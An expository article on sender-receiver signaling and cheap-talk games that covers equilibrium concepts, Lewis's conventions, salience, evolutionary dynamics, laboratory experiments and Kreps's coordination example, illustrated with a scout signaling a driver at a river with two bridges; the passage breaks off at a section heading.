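# Coordination between Senders and Receivers in Signaling and Cheap-Talk Games

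## Sender-receiver games and their equilibria

A sender-receiver game is a game-theoretic model of communication between two players. The sender knows something the receiver does not and chooses a message. The receiver sees only the message and chooses an action that affects both players. Economists use these games to study how workers show their ability to employers, and biologists have used them to explain the size of deer antlers. Most of these games have several equilibria, which are patterns of sending and interpreting messages that neither player would want to abandon alone. It is often unclear which equilibrium the players will reach, or how they could reach any.

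Suppose a scout goes ahead of a driver to a river with two bridges, one of which has collapsed. She sees which bridge still stands and ties either a white or a red cloth to a post at the fork in the road. The driver later sees the cloth and turns north or south. Both want him to get across, and the cloths cost nothing. If she ties white for north and he takes white to mean north, he gets across. White for south would work just as well if he also took it that way. But if she ties white for north and he takes it to mean south, he drives to the wrong bridge every time, which is worse than guessing.

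### The game

The survey chapter *Signalling* (Kreps and Sobel, 1994) gives the standard form of these games. Chance draws the sender's type t, which is her private information, from a set T. Both players know in advance the probability p(t) of each type. These probabilities are called the prior, which is symmetric when all types are equally likely. The sender learns t and picks a message m from a set M. The receiver sees m but not t, and picks an action a from a set A. The game then ends, and the sender gets a payoff of u(t, m, a) and the receiver gets v(t, m, a).

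In the example of the scout and the driver, T contains "the north bridge stands" and "the south bridge stands", M contains the two cloths, and A contains the two turnings. Both players get 2 if the driver reaches the standing bridge and 0 otherwise.

The sender's strategy is a code, a rule that assigns a message to each type. The receiver's strategy is a reading, a rule that assigns an action to each message. Either player may randomize, so in general a code gives a probability σ(m | t) that type t sends message m. A reading has to cover every message in M, including any that the sender never uses, and this requirement causes considerable difficulty.

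In a signaling game, the message itself may affect payoffs. Kreps and Sobel use the example of a car owner who knows whether her car is good or bad and can offer a warranty of zero to four months. The warranty is a message to the buyer, but it also commits the owner to paying for repairs. Cheap talk is the special case in which the message m drops out of both payoffs, leaving u(t, a) and v(t, a), where t is the sender's private information and a is the receiver's action. Messages then bind nobody and matter only through how the receiver responds. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) is the classic analysis of cheap talk. It studies a sender whose interests agree only partly with the receiver's. In equilibrium, she adds noise to her report, in effect naming only a range in which her information lies.

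### What counts as an equilibrium

In a two-player game, a Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, each of which is a best reply to the other: neither player can gain by changing strategy while the other's stays fixed. Here the sender's half of the condition is simple. Given the reading, every type sends only messages that bring it the highest payoff available. The receiver's half takes more work, because he has to infer the type from the message, and what he should infer depends on the code. He does it by Bayes' rule. The probability that he should give to type t after seeing m is

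μ(t | m) = p(t) σ(m | t) / Σ p(t′) σ(m | t′),

where the sum runs over all types t′. The top line is the chance that the type is t and sends m; the bottom line is the chance of seeing m at all.

Suppose a scout is unreliable in a way that the driver knows about. She ties a white cloth with probability 0.8 when the north bridge stands and 0.2 when the south bridge stands, and otherwise ties a red one. If the bridges are equally likely to be the one standing, the probability of north after a white cloth is (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. Likewise, the probability of south after a red cloth is 0.8. The equal priors cancel out of the formula, so these probabilities depend only on the scout's code, and the driver should take the bridge that the cloth indicates.

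Now suppose the prior is 0.9 for north and 0.1 for south, with the same code. A white cloth raises the probability of north to 0.72 / 0.74, about 0.97, and a red cloth lowers it to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), about 0.69. The driver should therefore turn north whichever cloth he sees, even though the scout ties red mostly when the south bridge stands.

Bayes' rule cannot be applied to an off-path message, meaning one that no type sends, because the denominator is zero. Nash equilibrium does not restrict the receiver's response to such a message. In an example from Kreps and Sobel, the receiver plans to blow up the world if he sees a particular message. Because no type sends it, he never has to carry out the plan, so it does not lower his payoff.

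Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, closed this gap by making beliefs part of the equilibrium. A sequential equilibrium of a sender-receiver game consists of a code, a reading and a belief about the type after every message, such that:

1. each type sends only messages that are best for it, given the reading;
2. after any message in use, the receiver's belief comes from the prior and the code by Bayes' rule;
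3. after every message, in use or not, the receiver's action is best for him given his belief.

After an off-path message, the receiver may hold any belief, but he must choose an action that is best given that belief. He cannot respond by blowing up the world, for example, if no belief would make that his best action. In games with longer sequences of moves, sequential equilibrium also requires beliefs to be consistent. Kreps and Sobel note that this requirement holds automatically in signaling games, and that when T, M or A is infinite, authors usually take the conditions above as the definition. Many authors call an equilibrium that meets these conditions a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Perfect Bayesian and sequential equilibrium differ in some games, but as Zeng (2025) points out in *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games*, every perfect Bayesian equilibrium of a signaling game is also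 sequential.

### Separating, pooling and babbling

An equilibrium is separating if different types send different messages, so that the receiver learns the type. It is pooling if all types send the same message, so that his belief stays at the prior. In intermediate cases, some types share a message and others don't, or a type randomizes between its own message and a shared one.

Every finite cheap-talk game also has a babbling equilibrium, in which the sender's message doesn't depend on her type and the receiver's action doesn't depend on the message. Since A is finite, some action a* maximizes the receiver's expected payoff under the prior, Σ p(t) v(t, a). Suppose he takes a* after every message. The sender's payoff is then u(t, a*) whatever she sends, so always sending the same message m₀ is optimal for her. After m₀, Bayes' rule returns the prior, and we can let his belief after any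 other message be the prior too. Then a* is optimal for him after every message, so all the equilibrium conditions hold.

Off-path beliefs aren't needed here either, because the sender could instead pick a message at random from all of M, using the same probabilities whatever its type. Every message is then used, and by Bayes' rule the receiver's belief after each one equals the prior.

The construction relies on messages being free. If m enters the payoffs, one type may like a particular message enough to send it whatever the receiver does, while another type avoids it, so the message carries information. This cannot happen under cheap talk. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, stresses that cheap-talk communication can break down completely even when the two players have identical interests, so the scout and the driver may do no better than if there were no post at the fork.

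In some cheap-talk games, babbling is the only equilibrium. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of a game theory course at MIT, gives two examples, a zero-sum game and a game in which the sender wants the receiver to choose the same one of two actions whatever the sender's type. When the players' interests agree, they can coordinate on either babbling or a fully revealing equilibrium.

### Two sources of multiplicity

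Games of this kind have many equilibria for two quite different reasons, and a cure for one may do nothing for the other.

One source of multiple equilibria is the receiver's freedom to believe what he likes after an off-path message. Michael Spence's 1973 model of education shows how wide a range of equilibria this allows. In the two-type version that Zeng uses, a worker's productivity t is 1 or 2, an amount m of education costs her m/t, and competition among firms sets her wage equal to her expected productivity given m. In a separating equilibrium, the less productive worker gets no education and earns 1, while the more productive worker gets some amount e and earns 2. The less productive worker must not want to copy the more productive one, so 2 − e can be at most 1, and e must be at least 1. The more productive worker must not want to skip education and earn 1, so 2 − e/2 must be at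 least 1, and e can be at most 2.

Every e from 1 to 2 satisfies both conditions, and each is an equilibrium if firms believe that anyone with less than e is the less productive type. With e = 1.5, for example, a worker with 1.2 would get a wage of 1, so no one chooses 1.2 and nothing contradicts the firms' belief. Similar beliefs support pooling. If the two types are equally likely, both can get the same amount of education at a wage of 1.5, provided that firms take any other amount as a sign of low productivity. This works for any common amount up to 0.5. If 90 percent of workers are the more productive type, the pooled wage is 1.9 and the limit rises to 0.9.

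So there is a continuum of equilibria of each kind, sustained by pessimistic beliefs about messages that nobody sends. Cho and Kreps (1987), in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria*, give this as the reason signaling games typically have so many equilibria. The best-known refinements, which are rules for discarding unreasonable equilibria, work by restricting these beliefs.

The other source is the freedom to match a code with a reading, which would remain even if no beliefs were in dispute. Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, tabulate a game with the same structure and payoffs as the scout and driver's. For the two bridges, with equal priors, each player's expected payoff is as follows.

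| Scout's code | White north, red south | White south, red north | Always north | Always south |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White if north stands, red if south | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Red if north stands, white if south | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Always white | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always red | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The columns are the driver's readings. Six cells are pure-strategy equilibria. Two are separating and pay 2. The other four, which pair a constant code with a constant reading, are babbling equilibria and pay 1. Both cloths are used in the separating equilibria, so no message is off-path and Bayes' rule determines every belief. That still leaves two separating equilibria, and the payoffs do not favor white for north over white for south. The philosopher David Lewis based an account of linguistic meaning on games much like this one.

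An unequal prior reduces the gain from a working code, but the players can still miscoordinate. If north stands with probability 0.9, a driver who ignores the cloth and always turns north expects 1.8, so a working code adds only 0.2. Both separating equilibria remain, and the payoff is still 0 if the sender uses one code and the driver reads by the other. The number of possible codes grows quickly with the number of types. With five types, five messages and a different best action for each type, players with common interests have 120 separating codes, each of which is an equilibrium when the receiver interprets it correctly.

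Gordon and colleagues regard this relabeling as fairly harmless. A white house is *blanche* in Paris and *biały* in Warsaw, but speakers in both cities pick out the same houses and their listeners understand them, which is what matters for prediction. They treat multiplicity as fundamental when it changes which types get which actions, as in the difference between a working code and babbling. That seems right for an economist who wants to predict behavior and can assume that the players have already settled on some equilibrium. It is much less comforting to the players, because a Parisian and a Varsovian meeting for the first time can't understand each other just because each language works at home.

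Players can settle on a code by learning it through repeated play. Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler (2026), in *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games*, study algorithms that adjust both players' strategies step by step toward higher payoffs. They prove that two standard families of algorithms converge to any strict separating equilibrium if they start close enough to it. An equilibrium is strict if each type has one message that is strictly best for it and the receiver has one strictly best action after every message. In their experiments, the algorithms reliably reached strict equilibria and did poorly with the others. Both of the scout's working codes are strict, but babbling isn't, because under babbling she is indifferent between the cloths. These results make babbling a less likely outcome for such learners, but whether white came to mean north or south would depend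 on where the learning began.

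## Coordinating on what a message means

The scout and the driver are playing a version of a game that David Lewis introduced in *Convention* (1969). Lewis wanted to explain how a word or signal can have a meaning that nobody assigned to it. W. V. Quine, who wrote the foreword, thought convention rested on a kind of indifference, since English speakers would have been no worse off if "big" had meant "small".

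In one of Lewis's examples, the sexton of Old North Church signals Paul Revere by hanging no lanterns in the belfry if the British soldiers are staying home, one if they are setting out by land and two if they are setting out by sea. In *Strategic Information Transmission: A Survey of Experiments and Theoretical Foundations*, Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) point out that the two men explicitly agreed on what the lanterns meant. The game is much harder for players who have no such agreement.

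### Two codes and nothing to choose between them

The simplest version has two types, t₁ and t₂, two messages, m₁ and m₂, and two actions, a₁ and a₂. Both players get 1 if the action matches the type and 0 otherwise. If p is the prior probability of t₁, each player's expected payoff is as follows.

| Sender's code | a₁ after m₁, a₂ after m₂ | a₂ after m₁, a₁ after m₂ | Always a₁ | Always a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
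| m₁ for t₁, m₂ for t₂ | 1 | 0 | p | 1 − p |
| m₂ for t₁, m₁ for t₂ | 0 | 1 | p | 1 − p |
| Always m₁ | p | 1 − p | p | 1 − p |
| Always m₂ | 1 − p | p | p | 1 − p |

When the types are equally likely, every p and 1 − p in the table is 1/2, and the game is the scout's game with its payoffs halved. Lewis called the two separating equilibria, which pay 1, signaling systems. The four babbling equilibria are at the bottom right. The other cells that pay 1/2 are not equilibria. At the bottom left, the receiver responds to the message, but the sender sends the same message for both types and would gain by sending different ones. At the top right, she does send different messages, and he would gain by responding to them instead of ignoring them.

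With n types, n messages and one right action for each type, a signaling system gives every type its own message. The first type can have any of n messages, the second any of the remaining n − 1, and so on, so there are n! systems. Three types allow 6 and ten allow 3,628,800. With m messages, where m is greater than n, there are m!/(m − n)! possible codes, as Dassiou and Glycopantis (2013) note in *A Tree Formulation for Signaling Games*. A scout with two bridges and three colors of cloth therefore has six possible codes.

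All these systems give the same payoffs. If two messages, such as white and red, trade places in both the code and the reading of any equilibrium, each type still ends up with the same action. Blume (2021), in *Meaning in Communication Games*, concludes that if one message can have a certain meaning in a solution of the game, any other message can have it too. Payoff dominance, the rule of choosing an equilibrium that is better for everyone, can reject babbling here but cannot choose between the systems.

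A rule that picks a single equilibrium from the payoffs alone can only pick babbling. Swapping the messages changes no payoff, so the rule must pick the same equilibrium before and after the swap. In an equilibrium that the swap leaves unchanged, each type sends m₁ exactly as often as m₂, so the messages carry no information. Two strangers who each pick one of the n! codes at random do no better than babbling, because the receiver is equally likely to take a given message for any of the n types and is right 1/n of the time.

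### The safe action

In Lewis's game, a receiver who has no idea which code is in use loses nothing by guessing, because he is right half the time, just as he would be if he ignored the message. If he also had an action with a higher expected payoff than guessing, he would lose by guessing.

Suppose that the driver can also take a long detour to a ford, which is passable whichever bridge has collapsed. The detour pays both players s, where s lies between 1/2 and 1. The types are equally likely. The driver is certain that the scout is using one of the two signaling codes, but he doesn't know which. Let λ be the probability he gives to the code that assigns m₁ to t₁ and m₂ to t₂. By Bayes' rule, after seeing m₁ he should give t₁ the probability

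(½ × λ) / (½ × λ + ½ × (1 − λ)) = λ.

After m₁, the expected payoff is λ from a₁, 1 − λ from a₂, and s from the ford. After m₂, the payoffs from the two bridges are swapped. So he acts on the message only if his belief in one of the codes, λ or 1 − λ, exceeds s. If the ford's payoff is 2/3, he must be more than two-thirds sure of one code before he acts on the message.

At λ = 1/2, the ford is his best choice for every s above 1/2. He knows that the cloth identifies the standing bridge, but he can't learn from it which bridge that is. Both players end up with s, though they would prefer either signaling system, which would give them 1.

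This outcome can persist even though neither player is making a mistake. If the driver always goes to the ford, the scout has no reason to prefer one code to another, so she might as well pick a cloth at random. If she picks at random, he is right to go to the ford. The safe action is best for every λ between 1 − s and s, a range of width 2s − 1. This range covers a fifth of the beliefs he could hold about the code when s = 0.6, and four-fifths when s = 0.9. Risk dominance, which compares how safe equilibria are when each player is unsure what the other will do, starts from the same kind of calculation.

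### Precedent and salience

The driver needs a reason to hold a λ well away from 1/2, and Lewis's theory of convention is largely about where such reasons come from. Blume, Lai and Lim paraphrase his definition of a convention as a regularity of behavior in a recurrent situation, resting on expectations and preferences that are common knowledge in the population. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) shortens the definition, treating conventions as the pure equilibria of a coordination game, such as all drivers keeping to the right or all keeping to the left.

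An explicit agreement would supply the expectations, but language can't have begun that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) cites Bertrand Russell's remark that we can hardly suppose a parliament of speechless elders met and agreed to call a cow a cow. Lewis had two other sources of these expectations in mind, precedent and salience. He took the underlying theory from the economist Thomas Schelling, and *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone* identifies Schelling's 1960 work on games of pure coordination as Lewis's starting point.

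Precedent is the simpler of the two. If the scout tied white last week when the north bridge stood, and both of them remember it, the receiver will expect white to mean north again. The scout expects this, so she ties white. Lewis's example is a helper who stands behind a truck and gestures to the driver as she steers into a narrow space. The helper gestures as he does because he expects her to respond in a certain way, and she responds that way because she expects him to gesture as he does.

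People meeting for the first time can't rely on precedent, so for them Lewis appealed to salience, the property of standing out. Schelling had found that people often do much better than chance at coordinating without communication, because they look for an option that is conspicuously unique. In a passage quoted in Gilbert's *Rationality and Salience*, Lewis adds that the option could even be uniquely bad, as long as it is unique in some way that the players "will notice, expect each other to notice, and so on".

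The trouble is in "and so on". White might suggest snow to a scout from Norway, and snow suggests north. To a driver from Argentina, snow suggests south, so he goes to the wrong bridge every time. Even two Norwegians may fail if neither knows where the other comes from. A driver who finds white-for-north obvious should act on it only if he assigns a probability above s to the scout's using it. She should use it only if she expects him to read it that way, which depends on what he expects of her. So salience has to be common knowledge to help, and Lewis has replaced common knowledge of the code with common knowledge of what stands out. Salience can still help people who grew up in the same place, because they share many such associations, but the help comes from that shared background and not from the game itself.

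Gilbert goes further and denies that rational players will necessarily aim for the salient option. The driver has a reason to choose it only if he expects the scout to choose it, and she is in the same position, so salience alone gives neither of them a reason. People do tend to pick the salient option, and they do well by it, but on Gilbert's view rationality alone doesn't explain why they pick it. Whatever the explanation is, it can work quickly. In *Instantaneous Conventions* (Misyak, Noguchi and Chater 2016), participants created new communicative conventions during a nonlinguistic task with a common goal.

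Players with common interests may need less common knowledge than Lewis required, at least once a code exists. Blume and Board (2013), in *Higher-Order Uncertainty About Language*, describe a customer who wants a bow saw. If she doesn't know the word, she may ask for a hacksaw as the nearest thing, so a clerk who hears "hacksaw" can't be sure what she wants. A customer who does know the word may be unsure whether the clerk knows that she knows it, and this uncertainty can extend to higher orders.

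In their worked example, the type is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the receiver also picks a number. Both players lose the square of the distance between the two numbers. The sender usually has two messages, one for low numbers and one for high, but occasionally she has only one. If it were common knowledge that she had both, she would divide the numbers at 0.5. When she has both but isn't sure that the receiver knows it, she divides them at 0.549. When she knows that he knows, but this is not common knowledge, she divides them at 0.510. If the receiver knows that she divides them at 0.510, the expected loss is 0.02086, compared with 0.02083 at the ideal division and 0.083 with no message.

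Blume and Board prove that higher-order doubts of this kind reduce payoffs only negligibly in common-interest games generally, but can eliminate communication when interests conflict. But the result concerns the best equilibria, and the scout and the driver, unlike the players in the worked example, do not start out agreeing on which message means "low".

### Evolution

Agreement may not be necessary if a population plays the game many times. Evolutionary game theorists study this with the replicator dynamics, a model in which players don't reason about each other, and a strategy's share of the population grows when it earns more than average and shrinks when it earns less.

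With two equally likely types, almost every starting point leads to one of the two signaling systems. Brian Skyrms gives the argument in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*. When nearly everyone babbles and earns 1/2, a few newcomers who use one of the signaling systems also earn 1/2 when they meet babblers. They earn 1 when they meet each other, so their numbers grow. Which system wins depends on the starting mix, which fits the idea that conventions are arbitrary.

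An unequal prior spoils this argument. Let all receivers take a₁, the right action for the likelier type, and let a fraction x of the senders always send m₁ while the others always send m₂. The receivers earn p. A newcomer who takes a₁ after m₁ and a₂ after m₂ earns

xp + (1 − x)(1 − p) = p − (1 − x)(2p − 1).

If p is 1/2, the last term is zero and the newcomer loses nothing by listening. If p is 0.9 and x is 1/2, he earns 0.5 while everyone around him earns 0.9. Listening then dies out before enough senders are informative to make it worthwhile, and the population stays in a pooling equilibrium. A more lopsided prior makes pooling more likely but also less harmful, since at p = 0.9 a population that ignores all messages still takes the right action nine times in ten.

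Pooling is less robust than this suggests. Josef Hofbauer and Simon Huttegger, whose results Skyrms reports, added a small rate of mutation, so that a few offspring in each generation adopt random strategies. If senders and receivers mutate at equal rates, pooling is unstable and signaling almost always evolves unless the likelier type's probability exceeds a threshold between 0.78 and 0.79. Above that threshold, the population may end up either pooling or signaling. If receivers mutate twice as often as senders, pooling is unstable whatever the types' probabilities.

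These calculations count every success as 1, but the stakes can differ. A correct response to a rare type such as "a predator is coming" may be worth far more than a correct response to "all clear". A type with probability 0.1 and a stake of 9 counts as much in the average as a type with probability 0.9 and a stake of 1. Skyrms also considers populations in which individuals tend to meet their own kind. With a prior of 0.8, the most resistant pooling state becomes unstable once this tendency reaches about 0.45, on a scale from 0 (random meeting) to 1 (everyone meets only their own kind).

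With three types and three messages, evolution can fail to produce a signaling system even when the types are equally likely. Two types may come to share one message while the third uses the other two. The players then succeed two-thirds of the time, compared with one-third under babbling, and in a mixed population no small group of newcomers can do better. Kevin Zollman's simulations ended in this state in 4.7 percent of runs and in a signaling system in the rest. A little mutation seems to eliminate this state. Skyrms had called the emergence of meaning "a moral certainty" in 1996, but he withdrew the claim because of results like these.

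### Experiments with meaningless messages

Blume, DeJong and colleagues (1998) ran Lewis's game in the laboratory in *Experimental evidence on the evolution of the meaning of messages*. In their simplest treatment, which Blume, Lai and Lim describe in their survey, six senders and six receivers met in random pairs for 20 periods. There were two equally likely types and two messages, A and B. A success gave each player a 70 percent chance of winning a dollar. After each period, everyone learned which types had sent which messages.

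The letters suggested meanings, but these did not help pairs coordinate. A goes naturally with the first type and equally with the first action, but the payoffs rewarded the first action only when the sender was the second type. In the first period, pairs succeeded 48 percent of the time, no better than chance. The rate rose to 65 percent in period 5, 74 percent in period 10, 88 percent in period 15 and 95 percent in period 20. In 11 of the 15 groups, every pair succeeded in the last period.

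The experimenters then removed even these associations by giving each participant a private set of labels for the messages. All three groups still started from no communication and reached complete success by the last period.

They also added a safe action, and it had no effect on the move toward full communication. This is surprising because the calculation with the ford seems to leave a doubtful receiver with no reason ever to act on a message. The public record probably explains the result, since a receiver could watch a pattern form among the other players and raise his λ above s without risking anything himself. In groups without that record, communication was much weaker in the final period.

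In *David Lewis in the Lab*, Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues (2015) showed players only what happened in their own pair. Groups of 12 played 60 rounds of each game, with symbols such as @ and # standing for the types and messages. When the types were equally likely, most players were using the same signaling system by the 30th round, although a few never adopted it. When one type had a prior of 0.7, seven of eight groups reached a signaling system or something close to one, and the eighth pooled. When the prior was 0.9, only four of eight groups reached a signaling system.

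These results are roughly consistent with Hofbauer and Huttegger's threshold, though eight groups at each prior are far too few to locate a threshold. The failures at 0.9 could have other explanations. Each sender saw the rarer symbol in only about six of the 60 rounds and so had little chance to learn a message for it. One group didn't reach an equilibrium. Its senders mostly sent the same message for both types, but its receivers kept treating the two messages as different and did worse than if they had ignored the messages.

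Coordination was harder with three equally likely types, and three of the ten groups reached a signaling system within 60 rounds. The other seven didn't settle into the partial pooling that the evolutionary models allow, and all ten groups were more successful at the end than at the beginning, so the seven may have needed more time. Bruner and colleagues ran a simple learning model on the same games and found that simulated players took 6,789 rounds on average to reach 95 percent success with two types and 43,993 rounds with three. The students learned far faster, perhaps because they already spoke a language and knew what signals are for, and because the instructions called the sender's choice a "signal".

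Message costs can break the tie between codes when one type is likelier than the other. In an experiment by Kris De Jaegher, Stephanie Rosenkranz and Utz Weitzel, which Blume, Lai and Lim also report, the sender could either send one message or stay silent, and in some treatments the message cost her a little. If the message costs c and the likelier type has probability p, sending it only for the rarer type costs (1 − p)c on average, while sending it only for the likelier type costs pc. Players successfully used the first code, which costs less, in the majority of rounds, but they did so less often when the message was free. If the types had been equally likely, the two codes would have cost the same and the players would have faced Lewis's problem again.

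Reinhard Selten and Massimo Warglien had pairs create codes from letters to describe figures that varied in shape and color, and charged the sender a little for each letter. Pairs developed a common code in 42 percent of cases. They did better when one player took the lead and the other adjusted than when both adjusted at once, since two players who both change their codes can still end up mismatched.

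### Partly shared languages

People usually start out sharing most of a language and are unsure about the rest. Roberto Weber and Colin Camerer studied what happens when two such groups have to merge. As Blume, Lai and Lim describe it, pairs of subjects looked at the same 16 pictures of offices, and one partner had to describe eight of them in a given order so that the other could pick them out quickly. Over 20 rounds, the descriptions got shorter. One pair first described a picture by its three people, two computers, ties and a woman with short blond hair, and ended up calling it "PowerPoint". Another pair called a picture "Uday Rao", because someone in it looked like a professor who had taught them both.

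Then the experimenters merged two pairs by moving one member of the acquired pair into the acquiring pair as a second receiver. The codes that worked best within a pair were the hardest for an outsider to learn. The newcomer to the pair with the "Uday Rao" picture, for example, did not know who Uday Rao was. Completion times rose after the merger, then fell over the next ten rounds but never returned to their earlier level.

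Blume models situations like this with a translation, a rule that turns the messages the sender sends into the messages the receiver perceives. If the translation turns two different messages into the same one, the players can express less. They may also be uncertain which translation applies, or one of them may know more about it than the other. The model covers cases ranging from no common language to a fully shared one. In *Language Barriers* (2009), Blume and Board show that when players with common interests make the best use of a language they only partly share, a message carries information about the sender's competence as well as her type, so a receiver who hears "hacksaw" has to consider both.

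How people behave without common knowledge seems to depend on the setting. *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) reports three experiments in which 802 people played a coordination game. Players could know something, and know that the other player knew it, without it becoming common knowledge. They tried to coordinate anyway, even when the shared knowledge was very shallow and the penalties for failure were huge.

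*Fragile Meaning* (Blume, Noussair and Ye, 2021) reports a sender-receiver experiment in which everyone understood what the messages meant and the players agreed on the best action for every type. Using the messages according to their meanings was an equilibrium that gave both players the most they could get. But a sender might not have every message available, and this was enough to disrupt communication. Receivers acted cautiously, and behavior was closer to a pooling equilibrium, in which receivers ignore messages and always take the same action. The effect was stronger when the pooling action was best for a wider range of beliefs.

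## Kreps's example: a coordination game inside a signaling game with equal priors

Receivers who doubt what a message means often choose a safe action. In an example that game theorists credit to David Kreps, they do so in equilibrium.

Suppose the scout has only one cloth left, and the two bridges are equally likely to be the one standing. If she ties the cloth to the post, the driver will cross by a bridge, but he can't tell from the cloth alone which one is standing. If she leaves the post bare, he takes the long way round by the ford. The pair could agree that the cloth means north, and then she ties it when the north bridge stands and leaves the post bare when the south bridge stands. They could just as well agree that it means south. If they have agreed on nothing, she may do best never to tie it.

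### Where the example comes from

Zeng attributes an example with much the same structure to Kreps and traces it to 1986, when Grossman and Perry's *Perfect sequential equilibrium* used it to show the coordination problem between a sender and a receiver. Economists were then debating which equilibria of signaling games to rule out. Banks and Sobel's *Equilibrium Selection in Signaling Games* (1985) had proposed a refinement that eliminates equilibria "which Kreps (1985) and others dismiss on intuitive grounds". Kreps's own statement of the coordination example is hard to trace, and Kreps and Sobel leave it out of their survey. The payoffs below come from Zeng's version and may differ from those Kreps used.

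### One useful message for two types

The types t₁ and t₂ are equally likely. Action a₁ suits t₁, and a₂ suits t₂. A sender who picks m₂ gets 1 if the receiver responds with the action that suits her type. A sender who picks m₁ gets 0.1 in every equilibrium. In the story, m₂ is the cloth and m₁ is the bare post. There are essentially three equilibria.

| Equilibrium | t₁ sends | t₂ sends | Receiver's response to m₂ | t₁ gets | t₂ gets |
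|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m₂ means t₁ | m₂ | m₁ | a₁ | 1 | 0.1 |
| m₂ means t₂ | m₁ | m₂ | a₂ | 0.1 | 1 |
| Pooling | m₁ | m₁ | a₁ or a₂, with equal probability | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Both types would like to send m₂, but the receiver can't tell which type sent it, so it can benefit only one of them. Before she learns her type, the sender expects a payoff of 0.55 from either separating equilibrium, and nothing in the game favors one over the other.

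In the pooling equilibrium, the receiver would toss a coin to choose his action if he saw m₂. If a mismatch gives the sender a payoff of x, then m₂ gives either type (1 + x)/2 on average. Both types stay with m₁ if this is at most 0.1, so x must be −0.8 or lower. If x is −1, neither type will send m₂ as long as the receiver would take each action with a probability between 0.45 and 0.55. But if he were certain to take a₁, t₁ would send m₂, and if he were certain to take a₂, t₂ would.

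If the sender could say which type she is when she sends m₂, the players could coordinate and both types would get 1. Zeng credits this observation to the economist Philip Reny. Without such communication, Zeng expects the players to end up in the pooling equilibrium, because nothing points them to either of the other two equilibria and the receiver randomizes to avoid being wrong every time.

That seems right for two strangers who play once. It would be less plausible for people who play many times, because the pooling equilibrium depends on how the receiver plans to respond to a message that nobody sends.

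Receivers lose nothing if those plans drift. Once receivers become slightly too likely to take a₁, t₁ gains by sending m₂. Receivers then see m₂ only from t₁, so they have good reason to take a₁, and the players have moved to the equilibrium in which m₂ means t₁. The experiments by Blume, DeJong and colleagues are consistent with this, since groups with a safe action still learned to communicate when they could see what everyone else had done.

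The intuitive criterion doesn't remove the difficulty, because all three equilibria pass it. Under this rule, proposed by Cho and Kreps, a receiver should not attribute an unexpected message to a type that could only lose by sending it. Either type could gain from m₂ if the receiver responded favorably, so the rule excludes neither. Kreps himself writes, in a 2023 passage that Zeng quotes, that "what is and isn't intuitive is largely subjective".

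Grossman and Perry's own concept, perfect sequential equilibrium, is more demanding. Roughly, the receiver must try to explain an unexpected message by finding a group of types who would gain from sending it if he believed it came from them. Here t₁ alone and t₂ alone are both such groups. Van Damme (1991), in *Refinements of Nash Equilibrium*, analyzes a similar game, in which this test rejects pooling because at least one type would deviate whichever action the receiver settled on. He objects that the test tacitly assumes the players can and do communicate, and he would rather include that communication in the rules of the game. The objection is a strong one in Kreps's example, because t₁ gains from m₂ only if the receiver settles on the explanation that favors t₁, and m₂ by itself gives him no reason to prefer that explanation to the other.

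### A better equilibrium and a safer one

The two separating equilibria in Kreps's example are mirror images, so the coordination problem might come only from the tie between them. The following illustrative game has no such tie. Types t₁ and t₂ are again equally likely, the messages are L and R, and the message affects both players' payoffs. Each cell gives the sender's payoff and then the receiver's.

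| Type and message | Receiver takes a₁ | Receiver takes a₂ |
|---|---|---|
| t₁ sends L | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| t₁ sends R | 7, 7 | 8, 0 |
| t₂ sends L | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |
| t₂ sends R | 0, 8 | 9, 9 |

The receiver wants to choose a₁ for t₁ and a₂ for t₂, whichever message he has seen, so he needs to infer the type. The sender can reveal it in two ways. In the direct code, t₁ sends L and t₂ sends R, and the matching direct reading is a₁ after L and a₂ after R. In the crossed code, t₁ sends R and t₂ sends L, and the matching crossed reading is a₂ after L and a₁ after R.

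Suppose the sender uses the direct code and the receiver uses the crossed reading. If the type is t₁, she sends L, he takes a₂, and they get 0 and 8. If the type is t₂, she sends R, he takes a₁, and they again get 0 and 8. We can calculate the payoffs for the other three combinations in the same way.

| Sender's code | Direct reading | Crossed reading |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Crossed | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

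This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, while any of them can catch a hare alone. Robert Aumann used these payoffs in an argument about whether players can reach the better equilibrium by talking. The direct code gives the sender 9 if the receiver reads it correctly and 0 if he doesn't. The crossed code gives her 7 or 8, depending on how he reads it. The receiver faces the same choice, because the direct reading gives him 9 or 0 and the crossed reading 7 or 8.

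Both matching pairs are equilibria of the full signaling game. In the direct equilibrium, both sender types and the receiver get 9, and each would lose 1 by deviating alone. In the crossed equilibrium, they get 7, and each would lose 7 by deviating alone. The receiver learns the sender's type in both, so the two equilibria convey the same information. They differ in what the players earn and in how much a player loses by making a mistake.

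A third equilibrium lies between them, and in it both players randomize. Let z be the probability that the receiver uses the direct reading. Then t₁ expects 9z from L and 8z + 7(1 − z) = 7 + z from R, so it is indifferent when z = 7/8. The same holds for t₂ with the messages exchanged. The receiver is indifferent between his actions if each type sends its direct-code message with probability 7/8.

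They then match on the direct pair 49 times in 64, match on the crossed pair once in 64, and mismatch the other 14 times. Each expects 63/8, or 7.875, which is more than the 7 from the crossed equilibrium. The mixed equilibrium is unstable, though, because every sender prefers the direct code if receivers become slightly more likely than 7/8 to use the direct reading, and the crossed code if they become slightly less likely. It is therefore better understood as a boundary between the two separating equilibria than as a prediction.

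### Why equally likely types cannot pool

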